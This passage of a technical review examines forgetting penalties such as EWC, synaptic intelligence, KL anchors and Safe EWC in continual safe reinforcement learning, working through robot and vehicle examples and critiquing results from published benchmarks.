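van de Ven recommends the exact version, on fewer images if time is short. That is sensible advice, but the evidence for the ranking is modest. The standard errors are around 0.7 points, so the gap of 1.6 points between the exact and correct-label versions is only about one and a half times its own standard error. The finding about $\lambda$ is more striking. On an easier digit benchmark, all five versions reached about 99% accuracy, but the batch version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A value of $\lambda$ copied from another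 paper is therefore nearly meaningless unless the Fisher code is the same.

In reinforcement learning, actions take the place of class labels. In the rollout of Coursey and colleagues, the saved policy chooses the actions, which corresponds to drawing a class from the network. The Gaussian formula corresponds to the exact version on a sample of states.

*Fishers for Free* (2025) avoids a separate Fisher calculation by reusing the running averages of squared gradients that many optimisers already keep. In image classification, this worked slightly better than the usual Fisher estimate. This result may not carry over to PPO, because the averages would come from a loss that depends on advantages as well as action probabilities.

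### Synaptic intelligence and memory-aware synapses

Two other methods keep EWC's quadratic form but measure importance differently. Synaptic intelligence measures it during training on the old task. At each training step, it multiplies a weight's gradient by the distance the weight moved to estimate how much that movement reduced the loss, then adds the result to a running total. At the end of the task, it divides the total by the square of the weight's overall displacement plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

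For example, if moving a weight from 0 to 2 reduced the loss by 0.8, its importance is 0.8/2² = 0.2. The penalty for moving the weight back to 0 is then 0.2 × 2² = 0.8, which equals the original reduction in loss. The method needs no separate rollout. With PPO, however, the loss is a poor measure of progress because each new batch of experience changes the loss function.

Memory-aware synapses rates a weight's importance by how sensitive the squared size of the network's output is to that weight, averaged over states. The method needs neither rewards nor action probabilities. But the derivative of $g^2$ is $2g$ times the derivative of $g$, so states where the output $g$ is close to zero add little to a weight's importance, even if $g$ is very sensitive to that weight. This could matter for safety when a robot has to keep still. In Continual World, the network's outputs specify movements of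 the arm, so they should be near zero when the arm has to stay still beside a coffee mug.

### Penalising changes in behaviour

All the penalties so far use changes in weights as a substitute for changes in behaviour. A designer can also penalise behaviour directly, by storing a set of states from the old task and a copy of the old policy, and adding this term to the loss:

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_A}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

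Here $D_A$ is the set of stored states and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. The weights can move any distance, as long as the policy behaves as before on those states.

EWC approximates this penalty. When $\theta = \theta^*$, the KL divergence is zero. It can never be negative, so this is its minimum and its first derivatives vanish there. For a small change $\delta = \theta - \theta^*$, the leading term is quadratic, and its second derivatives are the Fisher matrix:

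$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2$$

The last step drops the off-diagonal entries. With $\lambda = 1$, the EWC penalty is therefore an estimate of the average KL divergence on old-task states. This justification applies to any policy that assigns probabilities to actions, regardless of the loss used to train it.

The approximation can fail badly for large changes. Imagine a robot near its speed limit that either brakes or doesn't, and a weight that adds directly to the score for braking. If the old policy brakes with probability $p$, the Fisher value of this weight is $p(1-p)$. The table compares the true KL divergence with the Fisher estimate as training lowers the score:

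| Old chance of braking | Change in score | New chance of braking | True KL | Fisher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.1 | 89% | 0.00046 | 0.00045 |
| 90% | −4 | 14% | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 99.9% | −8 | 25% | 1.37 | 0.032 |

In the last case, the robot has gone from almost always braking to braking one time in four, and the Fisher estimate is about 43 times too small. When a policy chooses among discrete actions, greater certainty means a smaller Fisher value, so a thoroughly learned safety response may get the least protection. Gaussian policies have the opposite pattern because a smaller $\sigma$ raises the Fisher values. The grid worlds of Anisimov and colleagues have discrete actions, which may be one reason EWC failed to preserve safety there.

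A direct KL penalty avoids this error, but only on the states in its sample. It also requires storage for each task and extra computation at each update. However, the designer can fill the sample with the states that matter most for safety, such as those just below the speed limit. The replay method CLEAR includes a similar term, but Coursey and colleagues left it out of their replay baseline because they expected it to slow learning even further. Their benchmark results therefore do not show how well such a penalty retains safe behaviour. KL penalties are also common in training language models, though usually on the current prompts instead of old-task inputs.

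### Why a trust region is not an anchor

PPO and CPO use a trust region, which limits only how far each update moves the policy from its previous version. An anchor, by contrast, stays fixed throughout the new task.

Small policy changes can add up quickly over many updates. Coursey and colleagues used a KL target of 0.02 per PPO update. For a single Gaussian motor command with fixed $\sigma$, that lets the mean move by $0.2\sigma$. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by $20\sigma$ and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 200, which is 10,000 times the per-update target.

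A trust region also measures change on the wrong states for remembering an old task. While the damaged robot crawls, PPO measures how much the policy has changed in crawling states, so the policy's behaviour in walking states could change completely without affecting that measurement. EWC computes its parameter importances from the old task's states, and a KL anchor directly compares the old and current policies on those states.

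An agent can use both an anchor and a trust region, as Safe EWC does. The anchor cannot replace the trust region because its pull is zero at the start of a new task, so it does little to stop a single bad update at that point.

### How much forgetting the penalties prevent

In an early test of EWC in reinforcement learning, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in random order, with repeat visits. Human-level play earned 1 point, the most any game could contribute, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never retained more than one game. With EWC, the agent learned to play several games but scored less than ten separate networks would have.

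Besides EWC, the agent in that experiment had a module that inferred which game it was playing, a separate short-term memory for each game, and a few weights specific to each game. The penalty for a game started only after the agent had practised that game for 20 million frames. The result shows that EWC can work as part of such a system, but it does not show that EWC would be enough alone.

Later studies used robotic arm tasks and a wider set of measures. Wołczyk and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience, to train agents on a sequence of ten tasks, then repeated the sequence. *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a short paper by Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues at the 2025 AAAI conference, compared SAC with PPO on five of these tasks, with a million steps per task and 20 random seeds.

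Both studies use the Continual World measure of forgetting, the drop in a task's success rate from the end of its own training to the end of the sequence. They also report forward transfer, which compares how fast the agent learns a task in the sequence with how fast a new network learns it alone. Zero means no difference, and a negative value means that earlier training slowed learning. In the table, "success when learned" is the average success rate at the end of each task's own training, calculated by adding forgetting to final success.

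| Algorithm and sequence | Penalty | Final success | Forgetting | Success when learned | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, 20 tasks | None | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| | L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| | Memory-aware synapses | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| | EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| SAC, 5 tasks | None | 0.212 | 0.764 | 0.976 | 0.458 |
| | L2 | 0.639 | 0.072 | 0.711 | −0.886 |
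| | EWC | 0.817 | 0.051 | 0.868 | −0.127 |
| PPO, 5 tasks | None | 0.164 | 0.271 | 0.435 | −0.007 |
| | L2 | 0.348 | −0.016 | 0.332 | −0.138 |
| | EWC | 0.375 | 0.015 | 0.390 | −0.050 |

With SAC, even plain L2 nearly eliminates forgetting, but it makes new tasks much harder to learn. In the five-task study, it cut forgetting from 0.764 to 0.072, while forward transfer fell from 0.458 to −0.886. If a new network would average 60% success over its training on a task, a transfer of −0.886 would mean an average of about 25%, and EWC's −0.127 would mean about 55%. L2 and EWC differ little in forgetting, so the main benefit of measuring importance is that it leaves the network freer to learn.

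PPO without a penalty forgot much less than SAC did, but it had also learned less, with a success rate of only 0.435 when it finished training on each task. With EWC it forgot almost nothing but still ended at 0.375, because it had reached only 0.390 before any forgetting. Dziarmaga and colleagues likewise conclude that forgetting and weak transfer do not always explain PPO's poor performance. Safe EWC and CF-EWC are both built on PPO, so on tasks like these a better penalty could add very little to PPO's final success.

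Both studies also followed the Continual World design, whose known tasks and separate output layers make remembering easier than it would be for many deployed agents. Wołczyk and colleagues tuned each method for final performance, too. Even so, their agents learned the ten tasks no faster the second time, so low forgetting scores did not mean the network could readily reuse what it had learned.

EWC did much less well in a car-parking study. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car on perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel parking, with 500,000 steps on each. They report backward transfer, the average change in success on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence. PPO scored −0.904 without EWC, a loss of about 90 percentage points, and −0.764 with the best EWC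 setting they tried. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), an earlier paper on the same problem, also found that tuning EWC made no significant difference.

The parking results do not prove that EWC fails in general. Nolle and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ only between 0.5 and 10, and the best value can shift by orders of magnitude depending on the Fisher estimate. They saw slightly worse transfer to new tasks at 10, which suggests that a stronger penalty would have reduced learning somewhat. Still, a user who tries EWC with a few plausible settings could easily get the parking result instead of the arm result.

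In their comparison, SAC kept its perpendicular parking skill long after the task changed, and began to lose it only at around 1.25 million steps. Its buffer held a million steps, so it was still training on old parking data for much of that time. Wołczyk and colleagues emptied the buffer at every task change, and a test of a forgetting penalty should do the same. Otherwise the buffer's effect may be mistaken for the penalty's, or the reverse.

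### When the same observation needs different actions

No penalty can preserve performance on every task if two tasks require different actions for the same input. Suppose a vehicle's policy observes only its own speed, and the speed limit is 50 km/h in one task and 30 km/h in another. At 40 km/h the vehicle should speed up under the higher limit and brake under the lower one, but the network receives the same input in both tasks, so it must give the same action probabilities. If it brakes with probability $p$ and otherwise speeds up, it acts correctly with probability $p$ under the lower limit and $1-p$ under the higher one. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so raising $\lambda$ only favours whichever task was learned first.

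A compromise can be worse than either choice. If the vehicle has to pass an obstacle on the left in one task and on the right in the other, steering halfway means hitting it. Replacing EWC with an exact KL penalty would not help, since the two tasks require different outputs for the same input.

The network needs more information. The designer can add a task label to the observation, give each task its own output layer, or let the policy infer the task from recent observations. Wołczyk and colleagues chose separate output layers, noting that the agent's 12 input numbers do not reveal the task. Separate layers solve the conflict only if the agent knows which one to use, because the wrong layer could apply the wrong speed limit.

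The agent can sometimes work out the task on its own. In the Atari experiment, telling the agent which game it was playing improved its score only modestly over letting it infer the game from the screen. But Atari games look very different from each other, while a change in a legal speed limit may not show up in a vehicle's sensors.

Training on all the tasks at once can help distinguish a conflict between tasks from ordinary forgetting. When Nolle and colleagues picked a parking task at random for each episode, PPO reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on one task each. One network could therefore hold all four skills, and the losses when training in sequence were due to forgetting. If joint training fails, the cause is less clear. In Continual World, joint training reached a success rate of only 0.51, compared with 0.60 for EWC, but this rose to 0.65 when Wołczyk and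 colleagues put the tasks' rewards on a common scale. Before blaming a conflict, researchers can look for near-identical observations from two tasks and check whether any single action would be acceptable in both.

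## Bringing the safety cost into training

A forgetting penalty ignores the safety cost, so it preserves an unsafe policy as strongly as a safe one. Suppose a robot finishes training on its first task with a policy that exceeds the speed limit on 90% of steps. If later training happened to slow the robot down, EWC would resist the improvement.

Something similar probably happened with the simulated Ant. When Coursey and colleagues added EWC to PPO in 2026, average final reward rose from 3,282 to 3,645 and average total cost rose from 9,181 to 11,062. Results varied a lot between the five seeds, but we would expect a higher cost if the Ant got better at keeping a gait that was too fast.

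Keeping a safe policy is not enough either when the dynamics change. A certain brake pressure may stop a car in time on a dry road but not on ice. A perfect forgetting penalty would keep the KL divergence from the old policy at zero, so the car would brake with the same pressure on ice and crash. Coursey and colleagues found that violations increased at the start of tasks for PPO with EWC, Safe EWC and CPO, even though the safety rule had not changed.

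The cost therefore has to influence training directly. Coursey and colleagues tried putting it in the reward, in EWC's importance weights and in the loss.

### Cost in the reward

In 2025, Coursey and colleagues introduced Safe EWC as a small change to PPO with EWC. The agent trains on the shaped reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\, C(s,a)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth. The full algorithm, as they set it out in 2026, works like this:

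1. At the start of a task, empty the buffer of recent experience. Keep the network weights and the memory of earlier anchors, which is empty on the first task.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action, observe the reward and cost, and store $\tilde r$ in place of the reward.
3. When the buffer holds enough steps, compute $\delta_t = \tilde r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ for each one. This is how much better the step turned out than the critic predicted. A weighted sum of the current and later $\delta$ values gives the action's advantage.
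4. Update the actor on PPO's clipped loss, a term that encourages exploration, and the EWC penalty summed over every anchor in memory. Train the critic to predict the discounted total of $\tilde r$. Then empty the buffer and return to step 2.
5. At the end of the task, compute the importances as in ordinary EWC and add them to memory with a copy of the actor's weights.

On the two-legged HalfCheetah, with a $\beta$ of 5, a step at 4 m/s is worth about 4 − 5 = −1, while a step at 3.2 m/s, just under the limit, is worth about 3.2. This penalty also reduces the advantage of earlier actions that led to the speeding, so the robot learns to slow down before it reaches the limit.

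This changes which policy EWC preserves without changing the EWC formula. By the end of the task, the policy slows down near the limit because slowing earned more shaped reward. The anchor stores the weights that produce this behaviour, and the Fisher calculation gives high importance to the weights that the slowing depends on. When the robot later loses a leg and has to crawl, EWC resists changes to those weights too.

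The protection depends on what the policy had learned when the anchor was saved. In the 2025 experiment, Safe EWC had a higher safety cost than CPO on its early visits to the intact HalfCheetah, and a lower one by the fourth visit. As printed, the algorithm adds an anchor after every stretch of training and never removes one, so anchors from early, less safe visits stay in memory. For example, a weight that controls braking might be 0 after the first visit, when the robot still speeds, and 2 after the second, when it has learned to brake. If both anchors give the weight equal importance, their combined penalty is lowest at 1, halfway back to the unsafe setting. Replacing a task's old anchor after each later visit would avoid this, provided the newer policy is at least as safe.

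Safe EWC is closely related to Lagrangian PPO. Advantages add up in the same way as rewards, so with accurate critics the shaped reward gives

$$\tilde A(s,a) = A_r(s,a) - \beta\, A_C(s,a)$$

where $A_r$ is the advantage for reward and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Lagrangian version, which has a multiplier in place of $\beta$ and treats it as a learned price for violations. Safe EWC is in effect Lagrangian PPO with a fixed price and an anchor.

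Safe EWC applies a fixed penalty to violations but sets no limit $d$ on the total cost, so an agent that gains enough from a violation will still commit it. Coursey and colleagues write that an optimal policy under the shaped reward incurs no violations. On HalfCheetah, this is true only if the robot cannot sustain more than about 8.2 m/s, because above that speed it would get more reward by breaking the speed limit than by obeying it, even after the penalty. The fastest agents in the two studies averaged only about 5 m/s, so the problem did not arise.

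The safety penalty can also be too large. A mug lying flat subtracts 450 from the arm's reward at every step, which may largely explain why Safe EWC completed so few of the arm tasks.

It is also unclear how much the anchor contributes to Safe EWC's results. Neither study reports the obvious control, PPO trained on the same shaped reward without EWC. The ablation in the 2026 study adds EWC to PPO before adding either the shaped reward or the cost-weighted importances. The nearest available comparison is PPO-Lag, which penalises cost but has no anchor. Its normalised forgetting was 0.284 on HalfCheetah, against 0.180 for Safe EWC, and 0.001 on the Ant, against 0.051. The anchor may therefore have reduced forgetting on HalfCheetah and made no difference on the Ant.

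### Cost in the importance weights

CF-EWC was an attempt to add safety without changing the reward. It divides each squared gradient in the Fisher calculation by one plus the cost at that step:

$$F_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+c_n}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta^*}(a_n|s_n)\right)^2$$

Weights that mattered on costly steps get less protection, so later training can change them more easily. The size of this effect depends on the cost scale:

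| Cost at one step | Running robots | Arm | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within the speed limit | Mug upright | 1 |
| 1 | Over the speed limit | Mug tilted 1° | 1/2 |
| 25 | – | Mug tilted 25° | 1/26 |
| 90 | – | Mug lying flat | 1/91 |

With a cost of 0 or 1, the factor never falls below 1/2. Even a robot that speeds on every step only has its importances halved, which is the same as halving $\lambda$. Halving $\lambda$ is a small change for EWC. In 2025, Coursey and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 100 on HalfCheetah and found that a larger $\lambda$ did not necessarily reduce forgetting. Unsurprisingly, then, CF-EWC and ordinary PPO with EWC had similar average total costs on HalfCheetah, 6,294 and 6,423, with standard deviations of around 3,400 for both.

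On the arm, the factor can remove most of the protection. Suppose the mug falls flat at step 100 of a 500-step episode and stays down, and the squared gradients are about the same size throughout. The first 100 steps count in full, but the other 400 count as only 400/91, or about 4.4 steps. The importances are then about 21% of their usual size. After the fall, the arm may still be turning the faucet or closing the drawer competently, but CF-EWC gives that skill almost no protection. This could explain why CF-EWC forgot more than PPO with EWC on the arm (normalised forgetting of 0.510 against 0.366), although five seeds are too few to be sure.

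The result also depends on the cost's units. If the cost were the mug's tilt in radians, a mug lying flat would have a cost of 1.57 instead of 90, and the same episode would keep about 51% of its usual protection. Coursey and colleagues note that the cost may need to be normalised if its scale changes between tasks. Dividing by the sum of the factors instead of by $N$ would also help, because the overall strength of the penalty would stay roughly constant and the cost would affect only how the protection is shared among the weights.

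Neither change would fix the timing. The shove that topples the mug comes before the mug lies flat, while the cost is still low, so CF-EWC protects the shove almost fully and discounts the harmless movements that follow. It also discounts attempts to recover, which a designer would want to keep. A robot slows down after exceeding the limit on steps with a cost of 1, and an arm picks up a fallen mug while the cost is near 90.

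More fundamentally, CF-EWC never penalises a new violation. It makes some old weights easier to change, but the ordinary reward determines the direction of the change, and for a running robot that reward favours speed. Even if the factor were zero on every costly step, so that the weights involved only in speeding could change without penalty, nothing in the reward would lead PPO to slow the robot down. Coursey and colleagues likewise conclude that forgetting the parameters associated with unsafe behaviour was not enough to prevent future violations.

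Coursey and colleagues write that CF-EWC removes the cost-based reward shaping, but line 8 of their pseudocode (Algorithm 2) still computes $r_t - \beta C_t$. The text is more likely to be right, because neither the algorithm's list of inputs nor the published settings for CF-EWC include $\beta$, and CF-EWC's total cost on HalfCheetah was 16 times that of Safe EWC. A reimplementation that followed the pseudocode would combine the shaped reward with the cost-weighted importances, and the study reports no results for that combination.

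### Cost in the loss

Coursey and colleagues also tested whether Safe EWC could add its penalty directly to the loss. They trained a version on HalfCheetah with the original reward and an extra loss term of $\beta$ times the cost, with $\beta$ again set to 5. The table adds their separate result for PPO with EWC, which has no cost term at all:

| Where the cost enters | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
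|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (Safe EWC) | 1631.3 ± 240.6 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |
| Loss | 2036.6 ± 555.9 | 0.242 | 6422.6 ± 3476.4 |
| Nowhere (PPO with EWC) | 2036.6 ± 555.9 | 0.242 | 6422.6 ± 3476.4 |

They suggest that the cost term may have been weak compared with PPO's reward terms and the EWC penalty, and conclude that shaping the reward is the better choice.

But the last two rows match in every digit, including the standard deviations. Even a weak term would have altered the updates slightly, and small differences tend to grow over millions of training steps, so the results should differ at least in the last digits. The match suggests that the extra term had no effect on training.

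This would happen if the code added the recorded cost as a plain number. Suppose the robot was speeding on 8 of the 10 steps in a batch. The average cost is 0.8, and with $\beta = 5$ the loss goes up by 4. Changing the policy's weights afterwards cannot change those ten recorded costs, so the derivative of the extra term is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta\big(L(\theta) + \beta\,\bar C\big) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

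Raising $\beta$ to 5 million would make no difference. With the same random seeds, the two versions would produce identical agents.

This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and Coursey and colleagues do not mention the match. A mistake in copying the table could also have produced the match. Their code is public, and checking the line that computes the loss term would settle the question. Until someone does, the ablation should not count as evidence that adding the cost to the reward works better than adding it to the loss.

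A cost term in the loss has to depend on the policy's weights. The standard approach multiplies the cost advantage by PPO's probability ratio:

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,A_C(s,a)\right]$$

If we treat each step in the example as a separate decision, speeding costs 1 and the average cost is 0.8, so speeding has a cost advantage of 0.2 and staying within the limit has one of −0.8. If the new policy speeds with probability $p$, the expected cost advantage is $0.2p - 0.8(1-p) = p - 0.8$. This rises with $p$, so minimising the loss now makes speeding less likely.

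*Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) distinguishes the cost information needed to update the policy from that needed to update the Lagrange multiplier. The policy update needs a cost estimate that is differentiable with respect to the policy's weights, usually from a learned cost critic. The multiplier update needs only the measured cost, because it depends only on how far that cost is above or below the limit.

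Putting the cost in the loss this way is nearly the same as putting it in the reward, because both use $A_r - \beta A_C$. The main practical difference is that a shaped reward trains a single critic on reward and cost combined, so its predictions become wrong whenever $\beta$ changes. With separate critics for reward and cost, a new $\beta$ takes effect immediately. The Safe EWC code already trains a cost critic, but only to monitor safety.

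The PPO-Lag formula in the appendix of the 2026 study clips the reward and cost objectives separately, then subtracts the cost objective from the reward objective. PPO's clip is designed for a quantity that training maximises, so after the subtraction it no longer removes the incentive to keep lowering the probability of a costly action. The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by combining the two advantages first and clipping once.

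Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combined an EWC anchor with a separate cost gradient. They trained a robot arm to reach four targets in a simulator with randomly varied joint behaviour and sensor noise, and saved the policy as an anchor. They then adapted the policy to a physical arm or a more realistic simulation, one target at a time. An episode ends early if a joint reaches its safety limit. The cost is then the arm's distance from the target multiplied by the time remaining, which is roughly the penalty that ending the episode early would otherwise avoid.

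The direction of each policy update depends on the current cost. Well above the limit, the algorithm follows only the gradient that reduces cost, and well below it, only the gradient that increases reward. In a band around the limit, it blends the two gradients. If they point more than 90° apart, it first removes the part of each that opposes the other. For example, suppose the reward gradient is (1, 1) and the cost-reducing gradient is (−1, 0). Their plain average is (0, 0.5), which increases reward but does not reduce cost. After the correction, the gradients become (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), and their average is (−0.25, 0.75), which improves both reward and cost.

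During adaptation, Josifovski and colleagues set the cost limit to 10% of its earlier value and added the EWC penalty to the loss. The penalty applies at every cost level, so even when the arm is over the limit, the update does not only reduce cost. If the policy learned in simulation is unsafe on the real arm, the penalty makes it harder to correct. They did not apply the penalty to the reward and cost critics, so that both could adapt to the real system.

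### Options that remain untested

Coursey and colleagues name Lagrangian PPO under changing tasks as a promising direction. A learned multiplier would remove the need to choose a fixed $\beta$, but it has to survive task changes. *CSPO* (2026) gives the standard update, written here with $\nu$ for the multiplier and $J_C$ for the policy's current cost:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \nu + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

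An agent that trains without interruption already carries its latest multiplier into the next task, but that multiplier reflects only recent violations. A HalfCheetah without its front leg rarely speeds, so $J_C$ is close to 0. With a limit of 25 and the learning rate of 0.034 that Coursey and colleagues used on this robot, the multiplier falls by 0.85 per update. A multiplier of 5 therefore reaches 0 after six updates, though it may take longer with software that rescales the steps. When the leg is repaired, speeding goes unpenalised until new violations push the multiplier back up.

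One remedy would be to save the multiplier with each anchor and restore it when the task returns. On a new task, the multiplier could start at the highest saved value, which would make the agent cautious at first, and then fall if the cost stays below the limit. But the early penalty might be strong enough to stop the agent from learning the task, as may have happened to Safe EWC on the arm.

A multiplier can also become unstable when conditions keep changing. Baelde found that, under slow, periodic changes such as the daily cycle in online advertising, a mismatch between the cost estimate in the policy update and the measured cost in the multiplier update can produce growing oscillations. A smaller mismatch can cause them when the multiplier learns much faster than the policy. In three widely used code libraries, the multiplier's default learning rate was 117 to 167 times the policy's. For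 PPO-Lag on HalfCheetah, the ratio was about 113. The analysis covers a simplified linear system, was tested on one type of agent, and does not directly apply to the sudden loss of a leg. Still, just after a task change, a cost critic trained on the old body will be wrong, while the measured cost reflects the new body immediately.

Two papers from 2026 use parts of this idea. Tomashevskiy's driving agent adjusts both its penalty and its safety thresholds to predicted traffic, so it can become more cautious before violations occur. It has no anchor to preserve the policy. One of its rules divides the remaining safety budget by the number of steps left and forbids any action that would cost more than this share. This suits graded costs. When the cost is either 0 or 1, however, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps gives a starting share of 0.025, and the simple form of the rule forbids every violation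 until the last 25 steps. *SAMBAR* (2026) applies multipliers to forgetting in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, increasing the pressure to retain old skills for as long as the retention constraint is violated. A safe continual agent could use one multiplier for retention and another for cost, but neither paper tests this.

Another untested idea is to give the cost critic its own anchor, so that the agent remembers which situations were dangerous. This could easily backfire. EWC on the critic hurt performance in Continual World, and an anchored cost critic would adapt more slowly to a damaged robot, widening the mismatch that Baelde warns about. Saving a separate cost critic for each task and loading it when the task returns would keep the same knowledge without slowing learning on other tasks, but the agent would have to recognise the task.

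The importance weights could also do the reverse of CF-EWC and give extra protection to behaviour that matters for safety. Coursey and colleagues propose using EWC to preserve parameters that are important for safety, but do not give a formula. Multiplying each squared gradient by $1 + c_n$ would be a mistake, because it would give the most protection to the weights behind actual violations. The factor should depend on the harm that a different action could have caused. If a cost critic $Q_C(s,a)$ predicts the future cost of each action, one possibility is

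$$w_n = 1 + k\,\Big(\max_a Q_C(s_n,a) - \min_a Q_C(s_n,a)\Big)$$

with $k$ setting the strength. A robot just below the speed limit would get a large factor, because accelerating would be costly and slowing down would not, while a robot lying still would get a factor near 1. This is a graded version of the dangerous states that Anisimov and colleagues identify in their grid worlds.

Such a factor would not fully correct the low Fisher values of near-certain discrete choices. For the robot that brakes 99.9% of the time, a factor of 10 raises the importance of the braking weight from about 0.001 to only about 0.01. Multiplying a direct KL penalty by the factor instead would avoid this problem.

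## Setting the penalty strengths and handling task changes

Safe EWC has two strengths to set: lambda (λ) for the forgetting penalty and beta (β) for the safety cost. The right λ depends on the size of the Fisher values, and the right β depends on the units of the reward and the cost, so both have to come from trial runs.

### Choosing lambda on two tasks

The smallest experiment that can reveal forgetting uses two tasks and a return to the first:

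1. Train on the first task, then save the anchor and the importances.
2. Train on the second task with the penalty in the loss.
3. Stop training and test the agent on both tasks.
4. Repeat with other values of λ, using several random seeds for each.

The score on the first task shows how much the agent retained, and the score on the second shows how much the penalty hindered learning.

In 2025, Coursey and colleagues ran PPO with EWC on the intact HalfCheetah and then on one without a back leg, with λ set to 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100. Every value reduced forgetting compared with plain PPO, but forgetting did not fall steadily as λ increased. They chose 10, which kept performance on the intact body most stable and did not noticeably slow learning on the damaged one. They attribute the irregular pattern to the difficulty of optimising several objectives at once, but it could also be due to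 chance. In their main experiment, forgetting on the intact body averaged 26% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across seeds, and they do not report how many seeds they used for each λ.

In the 2026 study, Coursey and colleagues automated the search for λ. For each benchmark, they ran 50 trials on the first two tasks and scored each trial by averaging the final reward on the second task with the reward on returning to the first. The search also chose the network size, the batch size and the number of training passes. The selected λ was 12.926 for HalfCheetah, 11.24 for the Ant and 23.125 for the arm. The decimals mean little because each evaluation used only five episodes.

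The trial runs trained on each task for half as long as the main experiments did, partly to save computing time, since a single full run on the arm took almost a day. The shorter training was also meant to reflect deployment, where an agent will meet tasks that nobody could have included in the search.

This procedure has two weaknesses that a user can fix. First, averaging raw rewards gives more weight to the task with larger rewards. PPO with EWC earned about 3,600 on the intact HalfCheetah and 1,400 without the back leg, so a 10% loss on the first task lowers the average about as much as a 25% loss on the second. Dividing each reward by what an agent earns when trained on that task alone would put the tasks on the same scale.

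Second, the search for λ ignored the safety cost. Coursey and colleagues tuned λ for PPO with EWC, whose policy exceeds the speed limit, and reused the value for Safe EWC, whose policy mostly stays within it. A search for Safe EWC should train agents on the reward minus the cost and measure the cost when they return to the first task. It should reject any λ whose agent exceeds the cost limit there before comparing rewards.

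Even without a safety cost, the λ found by the search did not reduce forgetting on HalfCheetah. PPO's normalised forgetting over the full sequence was 0.242 both with and without EWC. A wider search might have found a better setting. The best λ can differ by orders of magnitude between Fisher implementations, so it makes sense to search in factors of ten first and then narrow the range.

### How separate penalties add up

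Tuning on two tasks finds a λ that works with one anchor, but both Vanderbilt studies keep a separate anchor and penalty for every stretch of training and add the penalties together. In the eight-stretch HalfCheetah sequence, the agent trains with one anchor in the second stretch, four in the fifth and seven in the eighth.

Suppose every anchor holds a weight at 1 with the same importance, and the current task pulls it towards 3. Suppose also that one anchor pulls exactly as hard as the current task. With $k$ anchors, the weight settles where $(\theta-3)+k(\theta-1)=0$, which is $\theta=(3+k)/(1+k)$:

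| Anchors | Combined λ | Weight settles at | Share of the distance to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 51.7 | 1.40 | 20% |
| 7 | 90.5 | 1.25 | 12.5% |

By the last stretch, the penalty is seven times as strong as the one used in the search. Because β stays at 5 throughout, the safety cost also loses influence relative to the penalty. Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that the growing penalty makes it hard to balance reward, forgetting and cost.

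Equal anchors are the worst case, because the pull on any one weight grows more slowly if each task relies on different weights. The benchmarks also barely test the problem. The last new body in the HalfCheetah sequence appears in the fourth stretch, when there are three anchors. Every later task is a return to an earlier one, and some of the anchors help. The arm starts its last new task with only two anchors. We can therefore infer little from either result about a robot that has to learn its tenth new task.

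Replacing a task's old anchor each time the agent returns would leave at most three anchors on HalfCheetah instead of seven. Dividing λ by the number of anchors would also keep the total penalty weight constant, but each old task would get less protection as anchors are added.

Separate penalties also count early tasks more than once, as Huszár (2017) pointed out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. Suppose a weight's best value is 0 for task A and 3 for task B, and the weight is equally important to both. Training on B with a penalty centred on 0 leaves the weight at 1.5, the best compromise. If task C does not use this weight, separate penalties centred on 0 and 1.5 still pull it back to 0.75 during training on C. The value 1.5 already accounts for task A, so the penalty centred on 0 counts A again.

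Huszár derives a single penalty centred on the latest weights, with importances summed over all earlier tasks. In the example, this leaves the weight at 1.5. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had noted that two quadratic penalties can be written as one, but doing so only rewrites the same sum and keeps the bias. Huszár adds that the bias may not show up in experiments that tune a separate λ for each task. The Vanderbilt studies use one λ for all tasks, so nothing offsets the bias there.

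He also describes a version that keeps a corrected centre for each task. In the example, B's corrected centre is 3, the optimum for B alone. When the agent returns to B, it can drop B's penalty, train, and compute a new one. This would suit a robot that alternates between a few known conditions, as long as it can tell which one it is in.

### Online EWC

Online EWC keeps one anchor and one running set of importances, however many tasks the agent has seen. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Progress & Compress*. At the end of task $k$, the algorithm saves the current weights $\theta^{(k)}$ as the only anchor and updates each running importance:

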